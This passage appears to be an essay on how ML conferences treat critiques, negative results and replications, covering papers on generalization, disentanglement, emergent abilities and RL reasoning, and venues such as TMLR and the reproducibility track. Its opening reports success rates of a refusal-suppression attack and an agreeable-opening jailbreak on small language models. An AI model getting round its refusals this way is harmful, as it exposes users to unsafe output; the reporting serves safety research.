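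Kuo and colleagues found a less consistent pattern across model sizes. Without an added safeguard, suppressing the refusal signal worked on 68% of requests for a model with 1 billion parameters, 59% for one with 3 billion and 85% for one with 8 billion, so larger models were not consistently safer against this attack. The agreeable opening, which relies on shallow alignment, raised the success rate from 15% to 30% on the smallest model but only from 13% to 20% on the largest. All three models are small by current standards, so these trends may not hold for the most capable systems.

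Reviewers can therefore ask authors for more than a plausible mechanism. A correct explanation should predict which other models will fail and which changes will help. Qi, Panda and colleagues partly met this standard with their repair and their choice of models. They chose Llama 2 and Gemma because they thought the safety training of these models was closest to that of leading commercial ones.

The objection is weakest for open-weight models. A company that runs its own chatbot can fix a fault for every user at once, but Meta can't change the copies of Llama 3.1 that people have already downloaded. A failure in that model therefore remains relevant as long as anyone uses it.

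## Critiques of popular techniques and of individual papers

A mistaken belief can misdirect research for years, while a failure in one chatbot matters less once its developer replaces the model. Papers that challenge such beliefs have won several of the top prizes at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Critiques of individual papers have mostly appeared in preprints, blog posts and smaller journals, even when the criticized paper had won a prize.

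### Networks that can memorize noise

A neural network often has many more parameters than training examples, yet it usually does well on new data. In 2016 the conventional explanation was that the network's design or regularization (techniques that discourage overly complicated solutions) stops it from memorizing its training set.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this by giving every training image a random label, which a network could fit only by memorizing. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a version of the Inception network fit all the random labels. Its accuracy on new images was 9.78%, about as good as guessing, compared with 85.75% when the same network was trained on the correct labels. On ImageNet, a larger network fit 95.20% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

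So an inability to memorize doesn't explain why networks succeed. Regularization isn't the main reason either, since two common kinds together raised accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images only from 85.75% to 89.05%.

The experiment also exposed a problem with a standard theoretical measure, Rademacher complexity. Give each of *n* training examples a random label *σᵢ* of +1 or −1, and let *h* be any model that the network could become. The measure is

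E[max over *h* of (1/*n*) Σ *σᵢ* *h*(*xᵢ*)],

or how well the best available model matches random labels on average. A value near 0 guarantees that a model will do about as well on new data as on its training data. A network that can fit any labels has a value of about 1, and the guarantee then allows any outcome. The theory is still correct, but it explains nothing about such networks.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* parameters can fit any labels for *n* examples of *d* numbers each. The network uses *d* parameters to turn each example into a single number. The next *n* parameters are the thresholds of *n* units, which rise so that the example with the lowest number activates only the first unit, the next lowest activates the first two, and so on. The last *n* parameters are the units' weights. Going from the lowest example to the highest, each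 weight can give one more example any label without changing the labels already set. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 brightness values each, so 103,072 parameters would be enough, and the Inception network had 1.6 million.

ICLR gave the paper a best paper award in 2017, and the finding has held up. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) also concludes from the experiment that networks generalize well although the set of models they can learn isn't simple.

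### Disentanglement without labels

Researchers who study disentanglement want a model to describe each image with a few numbers, each tracking one property, such as an object's size or color. By 2018 several methods were supposed to learn such descriptions without any labels. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that learning them without labels is impossible unless the method and the data both have some helpful structure.

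A simple case shows why. Suppose images depend on two independent factors, size *z*₁ and color *z*₂, which both follow the same bell curve centered on zero. Define two mixtures:

*u*₁ = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and *u*₂ = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2.

The mixtures are also independent, follow the same bell curve, and determine the size and color. A world whose images depend on size and color therefore produces the same images as a world whose images depend on the two mixtures. A method that uses only the images can't distinguish the two worlds, so if it finds the right factors in one, it finds the wrong ones in the other. The full theorem also covers more than two factors and other distributions.

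Locatello and colleagues acknowledged that their theorem might not surprise specialists, and pointed to similar results from 1999 on a related problem. A reviewer applying NeurIPS's current rules for Negative Results papers could have marked the theorem down for originality.

The experimental results were harder to anticipate. The team trained six methods with six settings each on seven datasets, using 50 random seeds for each combination, which produced more than 12,000 models. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. Differences between seeds were often large enough for a run with bad settings to beat one with good settings.

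There is also no good way to identify the lucky runs without labels. When the team took the settings that scored best on one dataset and used them on another, the resulting model matched or beat a randomly chosen one 59.3% of the time. When the measure of disentanglement changed too, this fell to 54.9%, barely better than chance.

The team found no evidence that higher disentanglement scores let a later model learn from fewer examples, but cautioned that the methods may not have produced well-disentangled descriptions. It suggested ways forward, such as labeling a small amount of data, and released its code and over 10,000 of the trained models.

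ICML gave the paper a best paper award in 2019. The longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), keeps the main conclusions but casts more doubt on the field's measures of disentanglement. The conference paper reported that all but one of these measures seemed to be correlated, while the longer version stresses that they don't always agree on what counts as disentangled.

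### Too few runs to tell which method is better

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns by trial and error, often by playing video games. Chance strongly affects the results, but most teams have enough computing time for only three to ten training runs per game. Even five runs on each of about 50 Atari games take more than 1,000 days of GPU time.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained five well-known methods 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small samples of these runs to see what a typical paper might have reported. The usual summary, a median across games, varied so much that researchers would need 50 to 100 runs for a reliable comparison. The method DER may well be better than OTR, although the published scores implied the opposite.

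Some apparent progress came from changes in scoring. Papers usually report a method's score at the end of training, but CURL and SUNRISE used a rule based on the best score during training. If a method's score bounces between 0.2 and 0.4, it gets about 0.3 under the usual rule and 0.4 under theirs. DER came out far ahead of CURL when Agarwal and colleagues scored it by CURL's rule.

The team recommended tools that work with a handful of runs, because telling everyone to do 100 would have been useless advice. It also released software for these tools. One tool is the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Suppose eight runs score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 5.5, where 1 is human performance. The ordinary mean is 1.0, so the method appears to play as well as a person, although seven of the eight runs fell short. The interquartile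 mean is 0.4. The team also wanted papers to report a range of plausible values, which researchers can estimate by resampling their runs.

NeurIPS gave this paper an Outstanding Paper Award. Other researchers have adopted its advice. For example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses the interquartile mean with 95% confidence intervals as its main measure.

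### Whether new abilities appear suddenly

An emergent ability is one that small language models lack and larger ones have, with a jump that nobody could have predicted from the smaller models. Such jumps matter for safety because a dangerous ability might also appear without warning. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the models.

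Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The model then gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵, and the average number of wrong digits is 5(1 − *p*).

| Chance of getting a digit right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 3.1% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 16.8% | 1.5 |
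| 90% | 59.0% | 0.5 |

The models improve by the same amount at each step. A researcher who counts wrong digits sees steady progress, while one who counts only perfect answers sees almost no progress and then a sudden jump. Small test sets exaggerate this effect. On 100 questions, the weakest model has a 78% chance of getting none right, so it would probably seem to have no ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on the GPT-3 family with multiplication and addition problems. When they counted wrong digits, the jump turned into gradual improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities earlier researchers had identified on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, depended on one of two all-or-nothing measures. This figure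 would be more convincing alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those measures.

Schaeffer and colleagues won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS 2023. In their paper's final experiment, they made ordinary image models appear to have emergent abilities by choosing a harsh enough measure of performance.

Researchers have challenged this critique more than the three earlier ones. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think it fully dispelled the idea of emergence. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two sets of exam questions and found a jump in performance even with continuous measures, such as the probability a model assigned to the correct answer. The jump came when a model's pretraining loss fell below a certain level. In *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer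 Transformers* (2024), a model without enough layers could not solve an artificial retrieval task at all, whatever the measure.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes on several continuous measures, but they happened while small models were training, and Schaeffer and colleagues were writing about differences between small and large models. A 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, and a November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, both conclude that the choice of measure explains some of the jumps but not all of them. That seems right, and it is compatible with the 2023 paper. Although that paper's title suggests a stronger claim, its text said only that emergent abilities may not be a fundamental property of larger models.

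### Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability

The critique of reinforcement learning by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, also depends on the choice of measure. Papers usually report how often a model solves a problem on one attempt. Yue and colleagues used pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, then for one problem

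pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ.

Suppose the original model solves problem A on 5% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves A on 90% of attempts and never solves B. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the original averages 3.5%. With 128 attempts per problem, the original averages 96%, because it almost always solves A at least once and usually solves B. The trained model averages only 50% because it still never solves B.

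Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in several model families and in tests of mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, with 128 attempts at each problem, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems before the training than after it.

One objection is that a model given many attempts may guess the right number without reasoning correctly. The team therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved in a set of school mathematics questions. The original model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. For a harder competition the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, but six problems are too few to prove much. The coding results are better evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

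NeurIPS (2025) honored seven papers that year, and this one was among the three runners-up. The main challenge to it so far comes from Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They point out why ordinary training has trouble with the hardest problems. A common algorithm compares each attempt's reward *rᵢ* with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem:

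*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − average reward) / (spread of rewards + a tiny constant).

If every attempt fails, every reward is 0, so every *Aᵢ* is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Cai and colleagues found the problems at the edge of a model's ability, showed the model a few worked solutions from a teacher, and then continued with reinforcement learning. Over three rounds, this raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

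The two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. The result for ordinary training agrees with Yue and colleagues, who had also found that learning from a stronger teacher can add new abilities. Cai and colleagues do show that reinforcement learning can be part of a training process that extends what a model can do, and they cite studies in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning did so. The critique is therefore safest as a claim about the methods common in early 2025.

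### Prizes in 2026

None of the six main-track papers that NeurIPS honored in 2026 has a mainly negative result. The closest, the runner-up on minimum description length, has a partly negative one. Among the others, one answers a question in learning theory that had been open since the 1990s, and another presents a method for deciding which wildlife recordings an expert should check.

ICML did honor a critique that year, naming *The Flexibility Trap* one of its two Outstanding Papers (Alekh Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards*). The paper studies diffusion language models, which can fill in the words of an answer in any order, while ordinary models write from left to right. Many researchers considered this freedom the main attraction. The paper shows that on reasoning problems, this freedom lets the models put off the uncertain words that decide which way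 a solution will go, which makes their solutions less varied. To fix this, it proposes making the models write from left to right during reinforcement learning. Gao Huang, the senior author, also worked on the paper by Yue and colleagues.

ICML praised the paper as "refreshingly counter-intuitive" and said the failure was far from obvious beforehand. The committee evidently valued surprise, but the paper also offered a repair, and ICML's explanation did not separate the repair from the failure.

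### Disputes over three celebrated papers

Critics of individual papers have had a different experience. *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) describes several disputes to support its case for such a track. Its lead author, Rylan Schaeffer, also won a prize for the critique of emergent abilities.

"Privacy for Free" won an Outstanding Paper award at ICML 2022. It studied data condensation, which replaces a training set with a much smaller synthetic one, and claimed that models trained on the synthetic data would perform well and also protect the privacy of the people in the original data. In a preprint, Carlini, Vitaly Feldman and Milad Nasr replied that the method was not measurably more private than a naive alternative, and that a standard privacy technique was better overall. They also found that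 the proof assumed something stronger than its conclusion.

The following year, ICML gave an Outstanding Paper award to Aaron Defazio and Konstantin Mishchenko for D-Adaptation. Their method chooses the learning rate (the size of the steps a model takes in training), which people normally tune by hand. Francesco Orabona disputed the work's novelty in a blog post called "Yet another ICML award fiasco", arguing that the core contribution was eight years old and that similar algorithms already had stronger guarantees. Defazio and Mishchenko had also reported that D-Adaptation matched hand-tuned learning rates on more than a dozen problems, which a practitioner could value even if Orabona was right about the theory.

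The third case is min-p, a rule for choosing the next token when a language model writes text. The rule discards every token whose probability is below some fraction of the most likely token's. With a fraction of 0.1, if the most likely token has a 50% chance, min-p discards everything below 5%. When the model is less certain and the most likely token has a 10% chance, the cutoff drops to 1%, so more options remain. Min-p's inventors reported that this made text more creative and more coherent, and ICLR selected their paper for an oral presentation in 2025.

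In the preprint *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer and two colleagues re-examined the evidence using the original paper's data and code, and concluded that it did not support the paper's central claim. On benchmarks, for example, min-p's advantage disappeared when every method was tuned over the same number of settings. Min-p's inventors responded with a new human evaluation that used a different task, but the critics thought this also failed to show an improvement.

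The position paper tells these stories from the critics' side. Orabona and the critics of min-p are among its authors, and it does not include responses to the objections against "Privacy for Free" or D-Adaptation. It acknowledges that each anecdote probably has two sides. The mathematical objection to "Privacy for Free" is the easiest to judge without hearing the other side, since anyone can compare a proof's assumption with its conclusion. Whether an old idea contains the core of a new method is more a matter of opinion.

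### How few readers cite a critique

People who rely on a paper may not see a published critique of it. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that classifiers are easy to fool because they rely on patterns that are real but fragile. Preetum Nakkiran responded with *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, which showed that some adversarial examples don't come from such patterns. The online journal Distill published his critique with other comments and responses from Ilyas and colleagues. According to Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, Nakkiran's critique has 2% as many citations as the paper it discusses.

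That figure sounds worse than it is. If the original had 5,000 citations, the response would have 100, which is respectable for a short comment. Many people also cite the original for reasons unrelated to Nakkiran's point. It would be fairer to count how many of the papers that repeat the disputed claim also mention the response. Nobody seems to have done this, and one pair of papers would not be enough.

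Doc2Vec, a method for turning documents into lists of numbers, is a more worrying case. Its paper has nearly 14,000 citations. One of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible, but a reader would have to piece this together from comments on several websites.

Even a correction that takes the form of a research paper may not lead anyone to revisit earlier work. An influential OpenAI paper on summarization gave a formula for how much a model's behavior changes when it writes *n* answers and keeps the best one:

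log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

The paper treated the formula as exact, but it gives only an upper limit. If a model always gives the same answer, keeping the best of four answers changes nothing, so the true value is 0, while the formula gives about 0.64. Two later papers corrected the mistake, though their titles refer to theoretical guarantees and don't mention a refutation. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues know of no attempt to check how the correction affects the studies that used the formula.

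### Whether breadth explains the difference

The position paper mentions further cases that help test whether conferences reward critiques of a whole field and ignore critiques of one paper. Keller Jordan found that the Sophia paper had compared its training algorithm with a badly tuned baseline. Andreas Kirsch, who is also one of min-p's inventors, checked a paper on training with less data and found that one of its two main techniques did not reproduce. Schaeffer and other colleagues disputed a *Nature* paper and two prominent NeurIPS papers in which neural networks seemed to develop brain-like navigation signals on their own. They found that the researchers had built the signals in through subtle design choices.

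| Work criticized | Where the critique appeared |
|---|---|
| "Privacy for Free" | Preprint |
| D-Adaptation | Blog post |
| Min-p | Preprint |
| *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* | Distill |
| Sophia | Social media |
| One paper on training with less data | *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal |
| Three papers on brain-like navigation | NeurIPS main track |

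The last row shows that a critique of a few named papers can get into a main track. That critique had a broader lesson about what neural networks can tell us about the brain, and its targets were well known. Agarwal and colleagues similarly named CURL and SUNRISE as examples of a problem across the whole field. Naming a target therefore doesn't rule out acceptance or even a prize, though it probably helps if the critique is useful to people with no interest in the target.

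In 2026 ICML's program chairs cut 53 award candidates to 22, partly by looking for lasting value and "interest beyond a niche subcommunity." Even a sound correction to one method will often fail to meet these formal criteria.

But the table doesn't show that reviewers rejected the other critiques. Jordan never wrote up the problem with Sophia because he thought the research community would not value such a paper. Carlini and Orabona may have wanted to respond quickly, and a blog post or preprint takes days while a conference takes months. Kirsch chose a journal that invites reproducibility studies and still had to push back hard against indifferent reviewers. His case is the only direct evidence here about review, and the journal accepted his paper.

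Some narrow critiques would also face reasonable objections at any venue. Even the track that Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues propose would reject submissions that only complain about attribution. Orabona's critique of D-Adaptation was largely about who had the idea first, though he could argue that it concerned the method's central idea.

The prize winners don't show how reviewers treat critiques in general, because a list of winners omits every critique that didn't win. If the conferences had received 1,000 critiques over the same years, they could have accepted 600 or only 50, and the same six could still have won prizes. Prizes are also a noisy measure of merit. ICLR (2026) calls its own selection "inherently subjective" and notes that experts may find some of the best research controversial, which is especially likely when the research contradicts their views.

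NeurIPS 2024 rejected the paper on shallow safety training that later won an Outstanding Paper award at ICLR 2025. Prateek Mittal, its senior author, said the key contributions had not changed significantly between the two submissions.

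## Tracks and venues for refutations, replications and negative results

Authors who expect difficulty getting a paper about a failure into a conference's main track can submit it elsewhere. NeurIPS has one track for evaluations and another for replications. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) does not require novelty or impact, and a series of workshops specializes in negative results. These options differ in how they judge papers and in how much an acceptance benefits the authors.

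### Evaluations and Datasets at NeurIPS

In 2021 NeurIPS created a Datasets and Benchmarks track for work that often fell outside traditional papers on algorithms. For 2026 it revised the track's scope and renamed it Evaluations & Datasets. The track now treats the measurement of AI systems as a research subject in its own right, so a paper can study how well an existing test works instead of introducing a new one.

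Authors choose one of eight contribution types, two of which particularly suit papers about failures. One covers replications, audits and stress tests of earlier evaluations, and the other covers empirical analyses, including "negative or critical empirical results." For both, NeurIPS tells reviewers to value rigorously supported negative findings. It also says that papers analyzing benchmarks or proposing evaluation methods don't need to beat a baseline.

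Reviewers of a replication or stress test in this track should check that a negative result is "deep and carefully controlled" and that readers can verify the claims independently. Authors who don't release their code must justify this, and reviewers can reject a paper that is too vague to assess without the code. Unlike the main track's Negative Results type, this track doesn't require the finding to contradict a popular belief, so a careful demonstration of something that many people suspected has a better chance here.

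To suit this track, a paper by the hypothetical team that broke the defense Reword would have to be mainly about the original evaluation. The team could use its new attack to show that the reported 6% attack success rate came from testing only one kind of attack, then check whether other defense papers relied on the same test. A critique of a proof or of a method's originality would be much harder to fit into this track.

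The track has its own chairs but follows the main track's general process. It forbids reviewers from using language models, while the main track ran an experiment with them in 2026. It treats the contribution types as a loose guide, so a paper that falls between two of them should be at less of a disadvantage than it might be in the main track.

Papers accepted to the track receive nearly the same credit as main-track papers. They appear in the same proceedings (NeurIPS, 2026), and authors present them alongside main-track papers. The track also has its own prizes. In 2026 its chairs chose one best paper and two runners-up from 15 candidates, according to NeurIPS.

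### A journal without a novelty test

TMLR has accepted submissions since 2022, with no annual deadline. Under its *Acceptance Criteria*, accurate and convincing evidence must support a paper's claims, and some of the journal's readers must be interested in the findings. A reviewer who is unsure whether readers would be interested should generally assume that they would be. Reviewers may not use this criterion to reject work for failing to set a new state of the art or for studying a method that isn't novel enough.

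The first test is more forgiving than it sounds because authors can pass it by claiming less. Suppose a team compares a model trained with some technique to one trained without it, giving each a separate set of 500 questions. Both get 80% right. The 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.05,

or five percentage points. The team therefore can't claim that the technique doesn't work, because a gain of three points could easily have gone unnoticed. It could test the models on more questions, or it could claim only that any gain is probably smaller than about five points. At a conference, the narrower claim might cost the paper points for significance. At TMLR it only has to interest someone.

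TMLR requires a replication to offer more than a repeated experiment. In the journal's own example, it could reject a class report that reruns a published paper's experiments if the report holds no general lesson, even if the students learned a lot. It could accept a systematic study of when the published method works, with practical advice for readers. TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* also exclude papers that merely reimplement an idea somebody has already reproduced.

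At TMLR, an action editor, whose job resembles an area chair's, assigns at least three reviewers and makes the decision. Authors can revise the paper while they discuss it with the reviewers, which NeurIPS doesn't allow. This helps with refutations because a reviewer may find a bug that the authors can fix within days. Rejected papers and their reviews stay public, so researchers could study how TMLR treats negative results without relying on authors to release their rejections.

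TMLR accepted 69% of the papers that reached a decision after review, according to *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024). The rate falls to 51% if one also counts withdrawn papers and those that editors rejected without review. That is still about twice the NeurIPS rate, but the two venues attract different submissions, so the same paper wouldn't necessarily have twice the chance at TMLR. The median time to a decision on a paper of ordinary length was 97 days, compared with 126 at NeurIPS that year.

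TMLR separates acceptance from prestige by awarding certifications to some of its papers. Its Outstanding Certification is meant to equal a best paper award at a leading conference. Its Reproducibility Certification goes to papers that mainly reproduce other work and add substantial analysis or insight. In 2024, editors awarded 22 Reproducibility Certifications, up from 8 the year before, and the journal published over 900 papers. Replications were therefore a small part of what it published, though other papers may have reported negative results.

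A journal paper can also reach a conference audience, since NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML invite some TMLR authors to present their work. NeurIPS (2026) selected 64 TMLR papers for its Journal Track that year. Reviewers may still be unsympathetic despite the written rules. Andreas Kirsch had to argue hard with indifferent reviewers before TMLR accepted his replication.

### The Reproducibility Challenge, step by step

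Joelle Pineau started the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) at ICLR 2018. Volunteers picked a paper, tried to reproduce its results and reported what happened. University courses adopted it as an exercise. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, the organizers recognized that replications bring researchers little credit in a field that rewards novelty, so they gradually increased that credit. They published the reports in ReScience, a journal for replications, switched to TMLR in 2023, and held their own conference at Princeton in 2025. In 2026 the challenge became an official NeurIPS track.

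Suppose a team wants to check a paper from ICLR 2025. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* sets out a process with these steps:

1. The team chooses its target, which can be one paper or several. The original work must have appeared in a top machine learning conference or journal in 2025 or later.
2. It submits its study to TMLR. The journal has to accept the study, with minor revisions at most, by September 30, 2026, and give it a Reproducibility Certification.
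3. It tells the MLRC organizers that it is interested. It can do this while TMLR is still reviewing the study or after acceptance. A TMLR editor can also nominate the study.
4. The MLRC committee checks that the study fits the track and decides whether it should be a talk or a poster. The committee relies on TMLR's review of the science.
5. The team presents the study in Sydney, one of the three sites of NeurIPS 2026. The paper belongs to TMLR's proceedings and does not enter those of NeurIPS. The team also can't present it in another NeurIPS track.

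The organizers suggested declaring an interest by June 4, which left 118 days for TMLR to reach a decision. The median time to a decision was 97 days in 2024, so a typical paper would get a decision in time, but one with a slow reviewer might not.

MLRC (2026) lists 16 accepted papers, while NeurIPS accepted almost 500 times as many in its main track that year. MLRC's organizers haven't published the number of submissions, so the acceptance rates can't be compared. Most of the titles don't show whether the replication succeeded. NeurIPS told authors that failures to reproduce are as valuable as confirmations.

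The 16 included at least one critique, Schaeffer and colleagues' paper on min-p, which had first circulated as a preprint. It won one of the track's two Outstanding Paper Awards. The paper it criticized had been an oral at ICLR. A refutation of a single celebrated paper can therefore pass formal review and win a prize at a major conference, although this one did so in a much smaller track than the one that honored the original.

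The Best Paper Award went to *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, in which Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an AI agent compare the claims of 100 randomly chosen NeurIPS 2025 papers with their code. The agent could retrieve code for 87 of the papers and found 609 discrepancies in these, such as missing code or a method that differed from its description. Eleven researchers checked 120 of the findings and judged 1.7% incorrect, or 10% if trivial findings are included. The agent could find the code that produced every traced result for only 8% of the papers. A discrepancy doesn't make a paper's conclusion false, but it shows replicators what to check first.

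The track is narrower than its description suggests. TMLR awards the certification only to replications that add insight, so a team that carefully repeats an experiment and simply gets a different result may not qualify, even though that result would help readers learn which successes are real. The date limit also excludes older targets such as Doc2Vec and D-Adaptation, which appeared before 2025 but which people may still rely on.

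Duplication seems to be less of a problem than TMLR's rules imply. Two of the accepted papers reproduce the same method for interpreting a type of neural network, and two others reproduce FACTER, a method for making recommendations fairer. Independent attempts to reproduce the same paper are valuable because a single failure could be the replicator's mistake.

Researchers may be able to share plain retests outside the usual publication system. In July 2026, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, by ICML 2026 Agent Repro, invited people to use coding agents to retest ICML papers and publish logs of what the agents tried and found, including failures. An automated judge checked the logs, and verified claims appeared on a leaderboard. The project offered $20 of computing credit to each of its first 750 participants. A place on the leaderboard probably won't help anyone get a job, but later researchers could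 use the logs to see which results somebody has managed to repeat.

### Position papers and workshops

A position paper argues for a point of view about the field, so it suits a critic whose main aim is to change what researchers do. When NeurIPS ran its first position paper track in 2025, it considered 496 papers and accepted 40, or about 8%, a third of the main track's rate. NeurIPS said the organizers wanted to give each paper more publicity and help its authors communicate with a wide audience. They later recommended that future tracks accept a larger share.

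Reviewers and area chairs assessed submissions, but authors filled in a survey instead of writing the usual reply to reviews. They could report a reviewer's misconduct separately. The organizers hoped to reduce bullying. This arrangement is risky for a critique because a reviewer who defends the criticized work may make a factual mistake that the authors need to correct in detail. The organizers also rejected some good papers as too technical for a broad discussion, so a critique that depends on new experiments or a long proof is probably better suited to another track.

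By contrast, the "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" (ICBINB) workshops invite papers on experiments with disappointing results. A workshop is a meeting of about a day on one topic, attached to a conference. The ICBINB workshop at ICLR 2026 was on negative results and limitations of language models. NeurIPS's *I Can't Believe It's Not Better (ICBINB)* lists another for December 2026, on failures of AI in biology. Because the topic changes, a team with a negative result in another area may have to wait for a suitable year.

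Williams announced in *ICLR 2025 workshop I Can't Believe It's Not Better* that reviewers would assess papers for rigor, novelty, clarity, reproducibility and depth of insight. Authors would hear back within about a month. Surprise was not required for acceptance, but the organizers planned a prize for the most surprising negative result and another for the most instructive paper.

A workshop paper carries less weight than a main-track paper, but a team can get comments on a failure at a workshop and then submit a fuller version elsewhere. NeurIPS and TMLR both consider work that has appeared at a workshop without formal proceedings. The 2025 workshop also offered publication in the *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*, the series that publishes ICML's papers. Authors who accepted would have had a formal publication sooner, but TMLR doesn't allow submissions to reuse text or results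 from such publications.

### What software engineering does

Software engineering researchers have tried giving replications and negative results their own track. One example is at the International Conference on Program Comprehension (ICPC), which concerns how people understand code. ICPC's 2026 *Call for Papers* invites replications that at least apply the original approach to new data, and negative results that are either not obvious or contrary to accepted wisdom. This is a lower bar than the one for NeurIPS's Negative Results type, since a result can qualify if people didn't know what to expect.

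ICPC is stricter than TMLR about weak experiments and doesn't want negative results that mainly reflect a small sample. Its reviewers would therefore probably reject the comparison on 500 questions, which TMLR might accept with a narrower claim. They also judge a study's depth, whether its materials are available and how much useful advice it offers.

Machine learning conferences could easily copy one of the track's formats, in which researchers who have published a method describe, in up to four pages, the sound ideas they tried before finding the one that worked. These failures would otherwise go unreported, because the successful paper has no room for them and none would fill a paper alone. Replications and new negative results can run to ten pages. All accepted papers appear in the conference's proceedings, so authors get an ordinary publication.

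| Route | What it accepts | Who reviews | Standard | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS Evaluations & Datasets | Studies of evaluations and data, including failures | Track reviewers and area chairs | Rigor and new insight | NeurIPS proceedings and separate prizes |
| TMLR | Most machine learning research, including replications | An action editor and at least three reviewers | Supported claims that interest some readers | Journal paper, sometimes with a certification or conference slot |
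| Reproducibility Challenge | Replications of work from 2025 or later | TMLR, then a committee that checks fit | TMLR's standard and added insight | TMLR paper presented at NeurIPS |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | Arguments about the field | Track reviewers and area chairs | Value for a broad discussion | Presentation at NeurIPS and help with publicity |
| ICBINB workshops | Negative results on a chosen topic | Workshop reviewers | Rigor, clarity and insight | Workshop presentation, sometimes with a publication |
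| ICPC replications and negative results | Replications, negative results and earlier failed attempts | Track reviewers | Sound method and useful lessons | Conference proceedings |

### The proposal for a refutations track

None of these routes is mainly for papers that show another paper to be wrong. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues argue that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR need such a route because they have no good way to correct what they publish. Journal editors can retract a paper or attach a correction. TMLR's editors, for instance, can retract a paper for an honest error and post a notice beside it. The big conferences generally leave corrections to the authors, and nobody can make an author withdraw an accepted paper that turns out to be wrong.

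ICLR lets the public comment on submissions, but the proposal gives an example of how little this may achieve. Schaeffer commented that a submission to ICLR 2025 had deliberately left out contrary evidence. The area chair decided to reject the paper but was overruled, and ICLR selected it for special attention at the conference. This is Schaeffer's account, and the people who overruled the area chair may have had good reasons.

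According to the proposal, improving ordinary review wouldn't solve the problem, because reviewers are volunteers with a few weeks to examine several papers, while a critic can spend months on one. Peer reviewers in the new track would therefore check the critics' work, and the conference would link each accepted critique to the paper it discusses so that readers of the original could find it.

Under the proposal, submissions would have to be correct, rigorous and constructive, for instance by suggesting a correction or a better practice. They would have to address a central claim or method, and discuss the research without discussing the researchers' character. Reviewers would give more credit for correcting influential work and widespread beliefs. Researchers could also submit critiques of their own papers. The proposal suggests that reviewers check whether the criticized authors know of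 the objections and have had a fair chance to respond. According to the proposal, review probably couldn't always be double-blind, because a critic may need to cite a public exchange with those authors as evidence. ICPC's track doesn't use double-blind review either.

The name "Refutations and Critiques" is deliberately broader than "Reproducibility," because an experiment can be repeatable and still support a misleading conclusion. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues give the example of model collapse, the idea that AI models will rapidly get worse as they train on text and images made by earlier models. Several prominent papers found this effect, but their experiments trained each new model only on the output of the one before it. Critics, several of whom also wrote the proposal, found little or no decline when new models trained on a more realistic mixture of real and artificial data.

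A simplified case shows why the assumption matters. Suppose each "model" only estimates an average, and the first estimate, from real data, has an error with variance *v*. The model then generates a new batch of data of the same size, with the same spread, around its estimate. If the next model sees only this batch, it adds another error of variance *v*, so after *k* generations the variance is

*k* × *v*.

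If each model sees all the batches so far, the latest batch is only 1/*k* of the data by generation *k*, and contributes only *v*/*k*² to the variance. The total is

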